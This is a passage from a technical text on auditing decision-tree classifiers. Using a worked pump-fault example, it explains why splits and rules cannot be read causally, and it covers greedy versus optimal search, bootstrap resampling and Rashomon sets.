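The way cases enter the data can cause a related problem. Suppose a workshop takes in only pumps that are faulty or have scratched paint, and scratches are unrelated to faults. Of 200 pumps, 50 are both faulty and scratched, 50 are only faulty, 50 are only scratched, and 50 are neither. The workshop has no record of the last group, so half of the scratched pumps in its records are faulty, but all of the unscratched ones are. Splitting on scratches therefore gains 0.252 bits, almost as much as splitting on overheating does in the pump example,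 and the learned rule would classify unscratched pumps as faulty.

Entry into the workshop is a collider here, a common effect of two variables. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider creates an association between its causes. Teng and Lin warn that splitting on a collider can introduce the same bias, so adding every available column to the table is not a safe way to fix confounding.

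### Features with many values

Suppose the pump table also has a column of serial numbers. A learner like ID3 would create 200 branches with one pump in each. Every branch has an entropy of 0, so the serial number's information gain is the full 1 bit, nearly twice the ticket's. The 200 rules classify every training pump correctly but cannot classify a new one.

Quinlan makes the same point about a feature with random values, and adds that dividing one value of a feature into two never lowers the gain. The bias also affected a real medical task, where information gain selected the patient's age, which had nine ranges, although specialists judged other features more relevant.

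Quinlan's correction is the gain ratio, whose denominator is the entropy of the feature's own values:

GainRatio(S, X) = Gain(S, X) / ( − Σᵥ (|Sᵥ| / |S|) · log₂ (|Sᵥ| / |S|) )

The serial number's denominator is log₂ 200 = 7.644 bits, so its gain ratio is only 0.131. The ticket and overheating each divide the pumps into equal halves, so their denominators are 1 bit and their ratios equal their gains, 0.531 and 0.278. If the learner takes the highest ratio, the ticket is back at the root, so the correction rules out the serial number, which is an accidental feature, but not the ticket, which is a proxy.

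Quinlan's full criterion, however, chooses the highest ratio only among features whose gain is at least average, because the ratio can be very large or undefined when its denominator is close to zero. With the three pump features, the average gain is (1 + 0.531 + 0.278) / 3 = 0.603 bits. Only the serial number reaches that average, so it would go at the root despite its low ratio. Adding one column with no gain would lower the average to 0.452 bits, and the ticket would then go at the root instead. An auditor who recomputes a gain-ratio tree therefore needs every column that the learner had, including those that don't appear in the tree.

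Missing values can raise the gain in a similar way. In Quinlan's example, a feature carries no information about the label. When one record's value for it is missing and the learner treats "unknown" as an additional value, the feature appears to have a gain of 0.16 bits. The ambiguous zeros in the pneumonia database could cause the same error.

CART makes only two-way splits, so it can't give each pump its own branch, but it is still biased toward features with many values. At a node with n records, a continuous feature offers n − 1 thresholds, while a yes/no feature offers a single split. Each threshold is another chance to fit the noise. Collecting more data does not remove this bias. Li and Melikechi prove that if no feature has any relation to the outcome, the probability that CART splits the root on a continuous feature approaches 1 as the number of records grows.

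The bias is also large in small samples. Li and Melikechi simulated tables with 200 records, 25 continuous features and 25 yes/no features, with 5 of each kind influencing the outcome. They ranked the features by how much splitting on each one reduced impurity in random forests, which average many trees. All 25 continuous features regularly ranked above the yes/no ones. A relevant feature outranked an irrelevant one with probability 0.80 when the features were independent and the effects linear. This probability fell to 0.71 when each continuous feature was correlated with a yes/no partner and could act as its proxy. When Li and Melikechi added a tiny amount of random noise to the yes/no features, giving them as many thresholds as the continuous ones, the probabilities rose to 0.94 and 0.86.

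For the pumps, this means a vibration reading with three decimals has an advantage over an overheating flag, even if vibration is irrelevant. An auditor should still ask about such a column before deleting it, because a threshold on the serial number, for example, might separate a production batch with a real defect from the rest.

### Trees grown from noise

A learner can grow a tree from data that contains no relationships. Li and colleagues created such a data set, with ten features whose values were random, half 0s and half 1s. C4.5 grew a tree from it, but their own method, which tests each split for a causal effect, returned no tree.

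Part of the explanation is that the learner picks the largest of many chance gains. For a useless yes/no feature, the gain multiplied by 2n ln 2, where n is the number of records, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. By this approximation, the largest gain among ten useless features is typically about 0.012 bits with 200 records, more than three times the average for a single useless feature. At a node with 20 records, it is about 0.12 bits, which is more than the 0.105-bit gain from overheating among the pumps with an open ticket. The auditor therefore needs to know the number of records and candidate features to judge a gain.

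A large tree can also memorise its training data. Ten yes/no features distinguish 1,024 kinds of record. With only 200 records, most are the only one of their kind, so a fully grown tree can reproduce their labels even if the labels are random. Such a tree is right about half the time on new records. Testing on held-out records therefore detects a tree grown from noise, but it does not detect the problem in the ticket and dating app examples.

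*On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* (2026) calls a split noise-driven if most of its apparent reduction in impurity comes from noise. Such splits tend to lie near the edge of a feature's range and leave very few records on one side, a pattern known as end-cut preference. The paper shows that this pattern persists even when the outcome varies with the feature, as long as that variation is smaller than the noise. An auditor can look for such thresholds. For example, the condition "vibration above 9.7" is suspect if it covers only three pumps, although a rare and dangerous state of the pump can produce the same pattern.

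The chi-square test gives the least protection at small nodes, where it is most needed. Quinlan cites a warning that the test is valid only when all the expected counts exceed four. At a node with ten records, half of them faulty, a feature that singles out four records has expected counts of two. The test also runs once for each candidate feature, so with 100 useless features and a 99% confidence level, on average one will pass at every node.

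### A perfect tree without causal support

A small tree perfectly classifies the 80 records in Li and colleagues' table. Recomputing the splits from this table is a good exercise because the result differs from the published figure.

| Records | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

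The tree in the figure tests A first, predicting outcome 1 if A is 1 and testing B if A is 0. The outcome is 0 for 20 of the 80 records, so the entropy at the root is 0.811 bits. All 40 records with A = 1 have outcome 1, and the 40 with A = 0 are evenly divided, so splitting on A gains 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. All 50 records with B = 0 have outcome 1, as do 10 of the 30 with B = 1, so splitting on B gains 0.811 − (30/80) × 0.918 = 0.467 bits. A greedy learner would therefore split on B first, whether it used information gain, Gini impurity or the gain ratio.

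The figure starts with A because Li and colleagues define the most discriminative feature differently. They take the records in which a feature equals 1 and compute the difference between the shares with outcome 1 and outcome 0. This score is 1 for A and for C, but only 1/3 for B. The score leaves out the records in which the feature equals 0, which is where B predicts the outcome best. Swapping the codes 0 and 1 for B would raise its score to 1 but wouldn't change its information gain.

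Their argument survives the correction, because comparing otherwise identical records gives the same result for B and C as for A.

| Feature | Gain at the root | Only group with both values of the feature | Records in it | Difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.311 bits | B = 0, C = 1 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 0.467 bits | A = 1, C = 1 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 0.311 bits | A = 1, B = 0 | 30 | 0 |

So whichever feature stands at the root, the records do not support calling it a cause.

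This kind of comparison, called stratification, deals with confounding by recorded variables, but it can't detect that a feature is an effect of the outcome, as the pump example shows. Among hot pumps, 97% of those with a ticket are faulty, compared with 31% of those without. Among cool pumps, the figures are 69% and 3%. Every group contains both kinds of pump, and the difference is about 66.5 percentage points in each, so the ticket would appear to have a large effect when it has none. Comparing pumps with the same ticket status also distorts the effect of overheating, which appears to be 28 points instead of 60. An auditor who wants to stratify must first exclude features that are effects of the outcome, and can identify them only from the causal graph.

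Rayegan and Menzies use a filter with the same weakness. It removes a feature if the feature's association with the label nearly vanishes once some other feature is known. With age in the table, the filter would rightly remove the dating app. In the pump table it would probably keep both features, because the ticket still carries 0.358 bits about the fault when overheating is known, and overheating carries 0.105 bits when the ticket is known. The filter can also remove real causes. Suppose the table had a column for a blocked cooling valve, which damages pumps only by overheating them. Overheating would fully account for the valve's association with faults, so the filter would remove the valve. Rayegan and Menzies acknowledge that the filter cannot establish the direction of causation.

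### When a causal reading is justified

An auditor can read the splits of a tree causally if four conditions hold:

1. Every feature in the tree is a direct cause of the outcome, meaning that it has an influence that does not run through the other features. None is an effect of the outcome.
2. No unrecorded variable influences both a feature and the outcome.
3. Cases did not enter the data through a process that depends on both the features and the outcome.
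4. The data contain enough records, and otherwise comparable cases differ in the feature in question.

Li and colleagues similarly assume, for their own method, that the table includes all the attributes that characterise an individual and that the sample is large and unbiased. Teng and Lin add that the treatment of one case must not affect the outcome of another, and that the treatment must not have hidden versions. Pumps can violate both requirements. If a hot pump slows down and its neighbour has to carry the load, the first pump's temperature affects the second pump's condition. Overheating from a lack of coolant may also do more damage than overheating on a warm day, although the sensor records both in the same way.

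Only the fourth condition can be checked mainly by counting records. The first three are claims about the process that produced the table, and an auditor has to argue for them from the causal graph and from knowledge of how people collected the data. Reading a split score as a causal effect therefore requires a separate, explicit causal model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues the same about scores that divide a model's prediction among its features, and finds that published papers have read those scores as causal effects.

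In the pump example, a tree that uses only overheating meets the conditions. When there are several causes, the tree may stop before it has used them all. Suppose the pumps in one hall overheat more often and also suffer from dust, and the table records dust but the tree never splits on it. The difference between the hot and cool leaves then includes part of the damage from dust, even though every recorded feature is a cause.

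### Why the order of the splits does not rank the causes

Even when all the conditions hold, the feature at the root need not be the most important cause, partly because the gain depends on how common a cause is. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a city with very few smokers, where smoking inevitably leads to lung cancer. Smoking accounts for few of the city's cancers, which the paper calls a small factual influence, but its potential influence is very large. Similarly, if only 10 of the 200 pumps overheat, and 8 of those 10 and 38 of the other 190 are faulty, overheating still raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 80%, but its gain drops from 0.278 to 0.056 bits. This is a serious limitation for a safety-critical component, because rare causes are often the ones it is meant to catch.

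Measurement error lowers the gain too. If the sensor gave the wrong reading for one pump in ten, regardless of whether the pump was faulty, the gain of overheating would fall from 0.278 to 0.173 bits. Overheating would damage the pumps just as much. The lower score is reasonable for prediction, because the component will have to work with the same poor sensor. Quinlan found that a correct tree learned from clean data could do worse on very noisy cases than an imperfect tree learned from similarly noisy data. But a cause with a poor sensor can end up below a minor cause with a good one, or drop out of the tree.

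The gain of a feature also depends on which features the tree has already used. The ticket and overheating together provide 0.636 bits about the fault. If the tree splits on the ticket first, the ticket's gain is 0.531 bits, which leaves 0.105 for overheating. If it splits on overheating first, overheating's gain is 0.278 bits, which leaves 0.358 for the ticket. In the extreme case, where one feature is an exact copy of another, a tree that has split on the original will never split on the copy. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, point out that the copy provides no further information about the outcome once the original is known, even if the copy is what strongly influences the outcome.

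In some cases, information does measure the strength of a cause. In the same paper, Janzing and colleagues require a measure of causal strength to equal the mutual information between X and Y when an arrow from X to Y is the only source of their association. The 0.278 bits for overheating are therefore the strength of its arrow to the fault. The 0.531 bits for the ticket are the strength of an arrow in the other direction, from the fault to the ticket. The learner compares the two numbers as if both described influences on the fault.

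Adding up a feature's contributions over the whole tree does not rank features reliably either. Li and Melikechi analyse an outcome that is the sum of a continuous cause, a yes/no cause and random noise, all independent and with equal variance, so the two causes are equally strong. With enough data, CART splits the root on the yes/no cause, which suggests that it matters more. But in a fully grown tree, the continuous cause receives two thirds of the importance and the yes/no cause one third. The yes/no cause can be used only once on any path, so all later splits, including those that fit noise, count towards the continuous cause.

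A feature can even be at the root without affecting any prediction. If an engineer forced the pump tree to split on overheating first, the learner would then split both branches on the ticket and produce the same four groups of pumps. The tree would still predict "faulty" for the two groups with a ticket and "sound" for the two without.

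## Checking whether another search or another sample would give other rules

Recomputing the splits shows why one learner chose its variables on one set of records, but a doubtful rule can arise in three ways. The greedy search may have missed a better tree, the sample may favour a variable by chance, or the objective, usually accuracy or purity, may reward a variable that the designers do not want. More records do not fix a poor search, and a better search does not fix a poor objective, so the auditor has to identify the source of the problem by changing the search, the sample or the objective while holding the other two fixed.

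### An interaction that greedy search misses

Suppose a pump breaks whenever exactly one of its two valves, A and B, is open, so the label is A XOR B. The table also has a column P, a proxy that agrees with the label 60% of the time.

| A | B | Label | Records | With P = 1 | With P = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
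| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Half of the records with A = 0 and half of those with A = 1 have label 1, so splitting on A gains 0 bits. The same is true of B. Splitting on P gives two groups of 100 records, one with 60 records labeled 1 and the other with 40. Each group has an entropy of 0.971 bits, so splitting on P gains 0.029 bits, and a greedy learner splits on P first.

After that split, splitting on A or B still gives no gain, because in each branch the share of records with label 1 is the same for both values of A and for both values of B. A learner that requires a positive gain stops there, with a tree that is right for 60% of the records. A learner with a depth limit of two adds a useless split and stays at 60%. A learner with neither restriction may eventually split on A and then on B, which separates the labels completely. That tree classifies every record correctly, but it has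 eight leaves and a condition on the proxy P in every rule. A tree that tests only A and then B is also fully accurate, with four leaves and no condition on P.

Pruning cannot turn the larger tree into the smaller one, because it collapses branches from the bottom and cannot remove the root while keeping what lies below it. Recomputing the splits would not reveal the problem either, because P has the highest gain at the root. A simple check is to score pairs of features. A and B together gain the full 1 bit, and a table with 50 features has only 1,225 pairs. The number of combinations grows quickly for interactions among more features, so an auditor needs a more systematic search for those.

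### What theory says about greedy trees

How much larger than necessary can a greedy tree become? Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, answer this for a function f of n yes/no features, with all 2ⁿ combinations of values equally likely and no noise in the labels. Their splitting criterion is influence, which differs from information gain. The influence of a feature is the probability that flipping its value, in a randomly drawn input, changes f:

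Infᵢ(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with feature i flipped) ]

The procedure scores each leaf by multiplying the influence of the most influential feature there by the probability that an input reaches the leaf. It splits the highest-scoring leaf on that leaf's most influential feature, and it stops when the tree disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. In the valve example, flipping A always changes the label and flipping P never does, so A has influence 1 and P has influence 0, and the procedure finds the four-leaf tree. But measuring influence requires comparing inputs that differ in a single feature, and a wide table of ordinary records contains few such pairs.

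Blanc and colleagues bound the number of leaves in terms of s, the number of leaves in the smallest tree that computes the function f exactly. A function is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the function's value.

| Functions | Permitted error | The procedure never needs more than | For some functions it needs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | no useful bound exists | 2^Ω(s) |
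| All | ε, between 0 and ½ | s^O(log(s/ε) · log(1/ε)) | s^Ω̃(log s) |
| Monotone | 0 | no useful bound exists | 2^Ω(s) |
| Monotone | ε, between 0 and ½ | s^O(√(log s) / ε) | s^Ω̃((log s)^¼) |

O and Ω mean "at most" and "at least" up to a constant factor, and the tilde means up to logarithmic factors as well. The lower bounds for zero error use functions whose smallest tree grows in proportion to n. The lower bounds for positive error hold for sizes s up to 2^Õ(√n) for general functions and up to 2^Õ(n^⅘) for monotone ones. With a fixed error, the procedure's tree can therefore grow faster than any fixed power of s, but not exponentially in s.

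To prove the upper bounds, Blanc and colleagues add up the influences of all features at each leaf, weight each leaf's sum by the probability of reaching that leaf, and total the results. This total is never smaller than the tree's error, and each split lowers it by exactly the score of the leaf that the procedure splits. An earlier theorem shows that a function with a small tree always has a feature of fairly large influence, so the total must keep falling at a known rate.

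ID3, C4.5 and CART have no comparable guarantee for all functions. When the target is the XOR of two of n features, a learner that scores splits by purity may grow a number of leaves proportional to 2ⁿ before it does better than guessing, although four leaves are enough. XOR is not monotone, and for monotone functions the feature with the largest purity gain at a node is always the most influential one, whichever impurity measure the learner uses. On these functions, the three programs therefore choose the same features as the influence procedure, though they may expand the leaves in a different order. Blanc and colleagues prove that their lower bound on tree size for monotone functions with nonzero error also applies to every learner that scores splits by purity. This disproved conjectures from 2004 and 2009 that greedy trees for monotone functions would stay close to the smallest possible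 size.

This part of the theory does not cover the pumps, even though the requirement that overheating never lowers the predicted risk of a fault is a monotonicity requirement. The theory assumes that all combinations of values are equally likely, which makes all features independent of one another. But tickets and overheating occur together, and results for independent features do not apply to proxies.

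### Searching for the best tree

An exact search needs an objective for the whole tree. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, minimise

R(tree) = share of training records misclassified + λ · number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of the records to be worth adding. Trying every tree is out of the question. Hu and colleagues count about 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth up to four on 10 yes/no features, and about 9 × 10²⁸ on 20 features.

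Their method is branch and bound, which discards large groups of trees without examining them. The search keeps the best tree found so far, along with partial trees in which some leaves are final and others may still split. The errors in a partial tree's final leaves plus the penalty for all its current leaves give a lower bound on the objective of every tree that can grow from it. If that bound is no lower than the objective of the best tree so far, the search discards all of those trees.

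In the pump data with λ = 0.01, the one-split tree on the repair ticket scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, so no tree with 12 or more leaves can beat it, even with no errors. Another bound uses records that have identical features but different labels. A tree gives all such records the same prediction, so it misclassifies at least as many as have the less common label. Across the four combinations of ticket and overheating, 2, 8, 8 and 2 pumps have the less common label, so any tree on these two features makes at least 20 errors, which is the number the ticket tree makes.

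Newer programs add dynamic programming. Van der Linden and colleagues explain that the best subtree on one side of a split doesn't depend on the other side, and that different sequences of tests often lead to the same group of records. The program therefore finds the best subtree for each group once and stores it. For trees of depth four on 100 yes/no features, their program took seconds with 100,000 records and minutes with a million. With 200 features and a million records, it took more than two hours.

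An "optimal" tree is the best only among trees built from the splits that the search receives. Many exact programs accept only yes/no features, so the analyst must first convert each numerical reading into a few thresholds. Van der Linden and colleagues used ten quantiles per feature in their main experiments. With 200 pumps, those quantiles would not include a threshold that separates the three pumps with the highest vibration from the rest, although such a threshold might mark a rare and dangerous state. The audit record should therefore list the thresholds along with the objective.

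A cheaper alternative is limited lookahead. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, describe the program SPLIT, which works as follows:

1. The analyst sets a maximum depth for the tree and a smaller lookahead depth.
2. The program searches all combinations of splits down to the lookahead depth, using bounds to skip hopeless ones, and judges each combination by how well it does when greedy splits complete the tree.
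3. It keeps the combination with the best objective.
4. It replaces the greedy subtrees below the lookahead depth with optimal ones.

In the valve example, a lookahead of one level is enough. When the program tries A at the root, greedy completion then picks B, and the tree is perfect. If the label were the XOR of three valves, one level would not be enough, because a two-way XOR would remain after the first valve, and the greedy part could choose the proxy.

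SPLIT relies on greedy choices doing little harm near the leaves. Babbar and colleagues collected near-optimal trees for six data sets to check this, and found that the share of splits a greedy learner would also have made generally rises with depth. They also prove that for any ε > 0 and any maximum depth d, there are data on which SPLIT with a lookahead of (d − 1)/2 is at least 1 − ε accurate, with high probability, while a purely greedy learner is at most ½ + ε accurate. Older lookahead methods sometimes produced worse trees than greedy learning because they still optimised purity a few steps ahead. SPLIT optimises the errors and size of the whole tree, and its objective on the training data is never worse than that of a greedy entropy-based learner under the same constraints. On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and an exact search took about 1,000.

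### How greedy and optimal trees compare on real data

The XOR example is extreme, and the usual difference is smaller. Van der Linden and colleagues compared CART with an exact search for the most accurate tree on 109 real data sets, tuning the size of both kinds of tree. With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were on average 1.3 percentage points more accurate on new records at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. CART without a depth limit was slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. Earlier studies disagreed about which method is more accurate, mainly because only some limited CART's depth.

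Their experiments on artificial data are more useful to an auditor because the true tree was known, with a depth of three and up to eight leaves. With more than 1,000 records, both methods classified all test records correctly, but CART used 11 leaves on average and the optimal method used eight. Both recovered about the same share of the true splits, but CART added more splits that were not in the true tree. The number of these false splits rose as the researchers added more features. A greedy tree can therefore predict perfectly and still contain conditions that played no part in producing the labels.

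More data did not remove the difference. With CART limited to a depth of four, one level more than the true tree has, accuracy levelled off at about 98% however many records it received. Additional records make the estimated gains more precise but don't change which split the greedy search chooses. In the valve example, P would still be at the root with a million records, and its gain of 0.029 bits would be too large to attribute to chance.

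Van der Linden and colleagues found that exact search fit noise more readily than greedy search only when they had little data and did not tune the size of the optimal trees. With tuning, the optimal trees were more accurate than greedy trees of the same depth, even after they added noise to the features or the labels. These results weaken the common objection that exact search fits noise more readily because it looks at so many trees. To guard against fitting noise, an auditor who runs an exact search as a check should choose λ or the size limit by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the records for testing.

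### The best tree for the wrong objective

On the pump data, exact search for the best one-split tree chooses the same split as the greedy learner. Splitting on the ticket classifies 90% of the pumps correctly, while splitting on overheating classifies 80% correctly. Larger trees on these features cannot do better, because any such tree makes at least 20 errors. Exact search can find interactions that a greedy learner misses, but it still chooses a proxy over a cause when the proxy scores better on the objective. It may even find proxies that a greedy learner misses, such as two columns that together reveal whether a technician has been at the pump.

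So the auditor should vary the objective too. *Optimal Decision Trees* (Van der Linden, 2026) extends exact search to other objectives and constraints, including unequal weights for different errors and fairness between groups. Suppose the designers count a missed fault as five false alarms. The ticket rule then has a weighted error of 10 × 5 + 10 = 60. A three-leaf tree that flags every pump with a ticket, and every hot pump without one, misses 2 faults and raises 28 false alarms, for a weighted error of 38. An exact search with a small penalty per leaf would choose this tree or one that makes the same predictions.

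With this change, at the start of a shift, when no new fault has a ticket yet, the three-leaf tree flags exactly the hot pumps instead of none. This improvement is partly luck, because if a missed fault counted as only two false alarms, the leaf for hot pumps without a ticket would predict "sound" again and the component would catch nothing. The tree also still uses the ticket, which the designers' first and third requirements forbid. No weighting of errors gives the search the information that a value will be missing when the component needs it.

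### Refitting on resampled records

An auditor can use the bootstrap to see how much a tree depends on its sample. This method treats the records as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from them.

1. Draw 200 records at random from the 200, putting each one back before the next draw. Some records then appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Grow and prune a tree on the new sample with the original settings.
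3. Write down which variables the tree uses and at which level each one first appears.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and count.

If several records come from the same pump, the auditor should resample whole pumps, because resampling single records would make the tree look more stable than it is.

Rayegan and Menzies show how unstable trees can be. They grew four trees from one data set about software projects, with 1,001 rows and 20 features, and changed only the random seed. The trees differed markedly in structure, in the features they used and in the explanations a reader would take from them. The learner, EZR, looks up the outcomes of only a small selection of rows, so a new seed can change which rows it trains on as well as how it breaks ties. A plain greedy learner that uses every row returns the same tree each time, unless candidate splits tie or the program randomises them. The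 four trees are therefore better evidence of sensitivity to the sample than of randomness in greedy search.

For a larger test, Rayegan and Menzies plan to grow 20 trees per data set on bootstrap samples and grade each feature. A feature has "no impact" if it never appears, "mild impact" if it appears occasionally or deep in the tree, and "certain impact" if it appears consistently near the top. They will measure disagreement by the Gini impurity of the grades, which is 0 if all the grades are the same and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two. They will also ask domain experts to grade the same features, to compare agreement among experts with agreement among trees. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the method before the experiment is run, so it has no results yet.

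A rough calculation suggests that bootstrapping the pump data would make the ticket, a proxy, look extremely stable and overheating, the real cause, look like noise. The two point to different labels for 52 pumps, and the ticket is correct for 36 of them. In more than 99% of resamples, the ticket rule would still classify more pumps correctly than the overheating rule, and the ticket would almost always be at the root. Overheating would survive pruning only if the minority label became the majority in one of the two groups where the readings disagree, which would happen in about 4% of resamples.

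Low counts can also mislead when several variables measure the same thing. If each pump had two equally good temperature sensors, small differences between samples would decide which one the learner used. Each sensor might then appear in about half of the trees, although every tree would depend on temperature. The auditor should therefore also use the causal graph to group variables that measure the same thing, and count the trees that use any variable in each group.

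The bootstrap is good at detecting splits that come from noise. At a node with 20 records and ten useless features, the chosen feature changes from one resample to the next, so a rule that depends on that split deserves little trust. The bootstrap cannot detect the wrong root in the valve example, because the search produces that root, and does so more consistently with more data. It also cannot supply cases that never entered the records, such as pneumonia patients treated at home.

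### Listing all trees that are about equally good

Resampling shows which trees the learner would produce from other samples, but not which other trees would fit the present sample about as well. Those trees form the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event, and used it for the observation that many different models can fit the same data well.

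Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use the same kind of objective as Hu and colleagues, the share of errors plus λ per leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times that of the best tree. Their program, TreeFARMS, enumerates the set completely:

1. It runs an exact search to find the best objective and multiplies it by 1 + ε to get the threshold.
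2. It searches again, but discards a partial tree only if its lower bound exceeds the threshold. It also switches off the bounds that are valid only for the single best tree.
3. For each group of records that the search has kept, it checks whether a leaf there could belong to a tree within the threshold.
4. It then goes through the possible splits of that group and combines every left subtree with every right subtree whose objectives add up to an acceptable total.
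5. It stores subtrees with the same objective together, which saves memory because very many trees share the same number of errors and leaves.

There are nine possible trees for the two pump features if each path may test a feature at most once. The table below lists them all with their scores for λ = 0.01.

| Tree | Number of such trees | Errors | Leaves | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket only | 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.12 |
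| Ticket, then overheating on one branch | 2 | 20 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Ticket, then overheating on both branches | 1 | 20 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Overheating, then ticket on both branches | 1 | 20 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Overheating, then ticket on one branch | 2 | 30 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Overheating only | 1 | 40 | 2 | 0.22 |
| No split | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.51 |

With a margin of 10%, the threshold is 0.132, and the Rashomon set contains the first three trees, which all have the ticket at the root. The tree that splits on overheating alone would enter the set only if the margin were more than 83%.

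On real data, a Rashomon set can be too large to read in full. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending in the United States, Xin and colleagues report 10¹² trees within 15% of the best when λ was 0.005, so they provide a way to sample from the set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the trees in order of their objective, starting with the best, so an auditor can stop after a chosen number. Van der Linden reports that listing trees in this way was at least ten times faster than the previous best method. Xin and colleagues found that random forests, which also produce many trees, do not sample the Rashomon set effectively.

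The auditor mainly wants to know whether an equally good tree avoids the suspect variable, and can find out without the full list. The auditor can delete the variable's column, run one exact search on the rest and compare the result with the threshold. The Rashomon set contains a tree without the variable exactly when the best such tree is within the threshold. For example, suppose the pumps also had a vibration sensor and the best rule based on it made 22 errors in 200 records. Its objective would be 0.11 + 0.02 = 0.13, so the designers could drop the ticket and accept two more errors. They would still have to ask how vibration is related to faults.

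An auditor can search the full set for a tree that meets requirements that deleting a column cannot enforce, such as that overheating never lowers the predicted risk or that the tree tests a safety limit first. Xin and colleagues mention agreement with causal hypotheses and with expected trends as reasons to choose one near-optimal tree over another. The set also gives a range for the importance of each variable, called model class reliance. Every good tree depends on a variable if the lower end of its range is high, and none does if the upper end is low. In the valve example, with a small margin, every tree in the set depends on both A and B and none depends on P, which would correct an auditor who had seen only the greedy tree.

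The right margin depends partly on how it is defined. Xin and colleagues multiply the best objective by 1 + ε, while Babbar and colleagues add ε to it. With the ticket tree's objective of 0.12 and an ε of 0.02, multiplying gives a threshold of 0.1224, which admits only that tree, and adding gives 0.14, which admits four more. The sampling error is a reasonable guide to the size of the margin. An accuracy of 90% on 200 records has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a much narrower margin could exclude trees that the data can't clearly distinguish from the best one.

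Approximate methods can answer a related question for larger tables. RESPLIT, an extension of SPLIT, finds promising upper parts of trees first and then calls TreeFARMS to complete them. In the experiments of Babbar and colleagues, which repeated the enumeration on ten bootstrap samples, RESPLIT reduced the computing time on the bicycle data from about four hours to about three minutes and gave almost the same importance scores as full enumeration. Not all the trees it returned belonged to the exact set. For the bicycle data 97% did, but for a data set on HIV only 53% did, although nearly all the others were within 0.01 of the threshold. RESPLIT's output can show that a ticket-free tree exists, but finding none there does not rule one out, because these figures do not measure how many trees RESPLIT missed.

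### Why a stable rule can still be non-causal

The ticket rule passes all of these checks. Greedy and exact search both choose it, almost every resample leads to it, and every tree within 10% of the best begins with it. The checks agree because they all use the same records, in which technicians had already inspected the pumps. Resampling changes how often each pump appears in the data but not the technicians' habits. More records from the same process would make any learner that picks the most accurate one-split tree more likely to choose the ticket. For the same reason, agreement between different kinds of model adds little evidence, as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia project showed.

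The Rashomon set has the same limitation, because "equally good" is also measured on those records. On them, removing the ticket lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, although none of the three trees in the set would catch a new fault at the start of a shift. An auditor who finds no good tree without the suspect variable has learned how much that variable improves accuracy on the training data, but this is not a reason to keep it.

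Running a program that infers causal graphs from the same table would not give the auditor the missing causal evidence either. Rayegan and Menzies cite a study of such programs on software data in which more than half of the arrows typically changed after small changes to the data or the settings. The arrow between the number of lines of code and the number of bugs pointed in opposite directions in two releases of the same program. Even an arrow that stayed the same in every run would depend on assumptions that resampling the table cannot test, such as the absence of unrecorded common causes.

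## Reading a single rule without taking every condition for a reason

People rarely read a whole tree. When an alarm goes off, an engineer looks at the one rule that triggered it and takes its conditions as the reasons. This can mislead even when every search and every sample leads to the same tree. A rule lists every condition on the path to its leaf, and the learner may have chosen some of those splits because they helped classify examples that end up in other leaves.

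### Conditions that a leaf inherits

Before pruning, the pump tree splits first on whether a ticket is open and then, in both branches, on whether the pump is overheating. One of its four rules is "if a ticket is open and the pump is not overheating, then faulty". This rule is right for only 18 of 26 pumps (69%), while "if a ticket is open, then faulty" is right for 90 of 100, so a pump with an open ticket is less likely to be faulty if it is not overheating. A reader who takes every condition for a reason could wrongly conclude that staying cool is a sign of a fault.

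The condition is there because the learner scores a split on both branches together. Among the pumps with a ticket, splitting on overheating lowers the entropy for the 74 hot ones but raises it for the 26 cool ones. The weighted average still falls, so the learner makes the split, and the rule for the cool pumps gains a condition even though the split helped only with the hot ones. A split near the root adds a condition to the rule for every leaf below it, so long rules tend to collect such conditions.

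Reading one rule alone can also suggest a violation that does not exist. The designers required that recorded overheating never lower the predicted risk, and this rule seems to link a fault to the absence of overheating. Yet among pumps with a ticket, 97% of those with recorded overheating are faulty, so the tree meets the requirement there. To see the direction of a condition's effect, an auditor has to compare leaves that differ in that condition. Writing down the share of faulty pumps after each step of the rule also helps. Here, it rises from 50% to 90% and then falls to 69%.

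### Why one branch gains what the other loses

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance-Aware Rule*, trace these conditions to a simple fact about averages. If a two-way split sends a share w of a node's records to the left, then the share p of records with a given label satisfies

p = w · p(left) + (1 − w) · p(right)

For the pumps with a ticket, this is 0.90 = 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692. Whenever a split changes the proportions, one branch has a higher share of faulty pumps than the node above and the other has a lower share.

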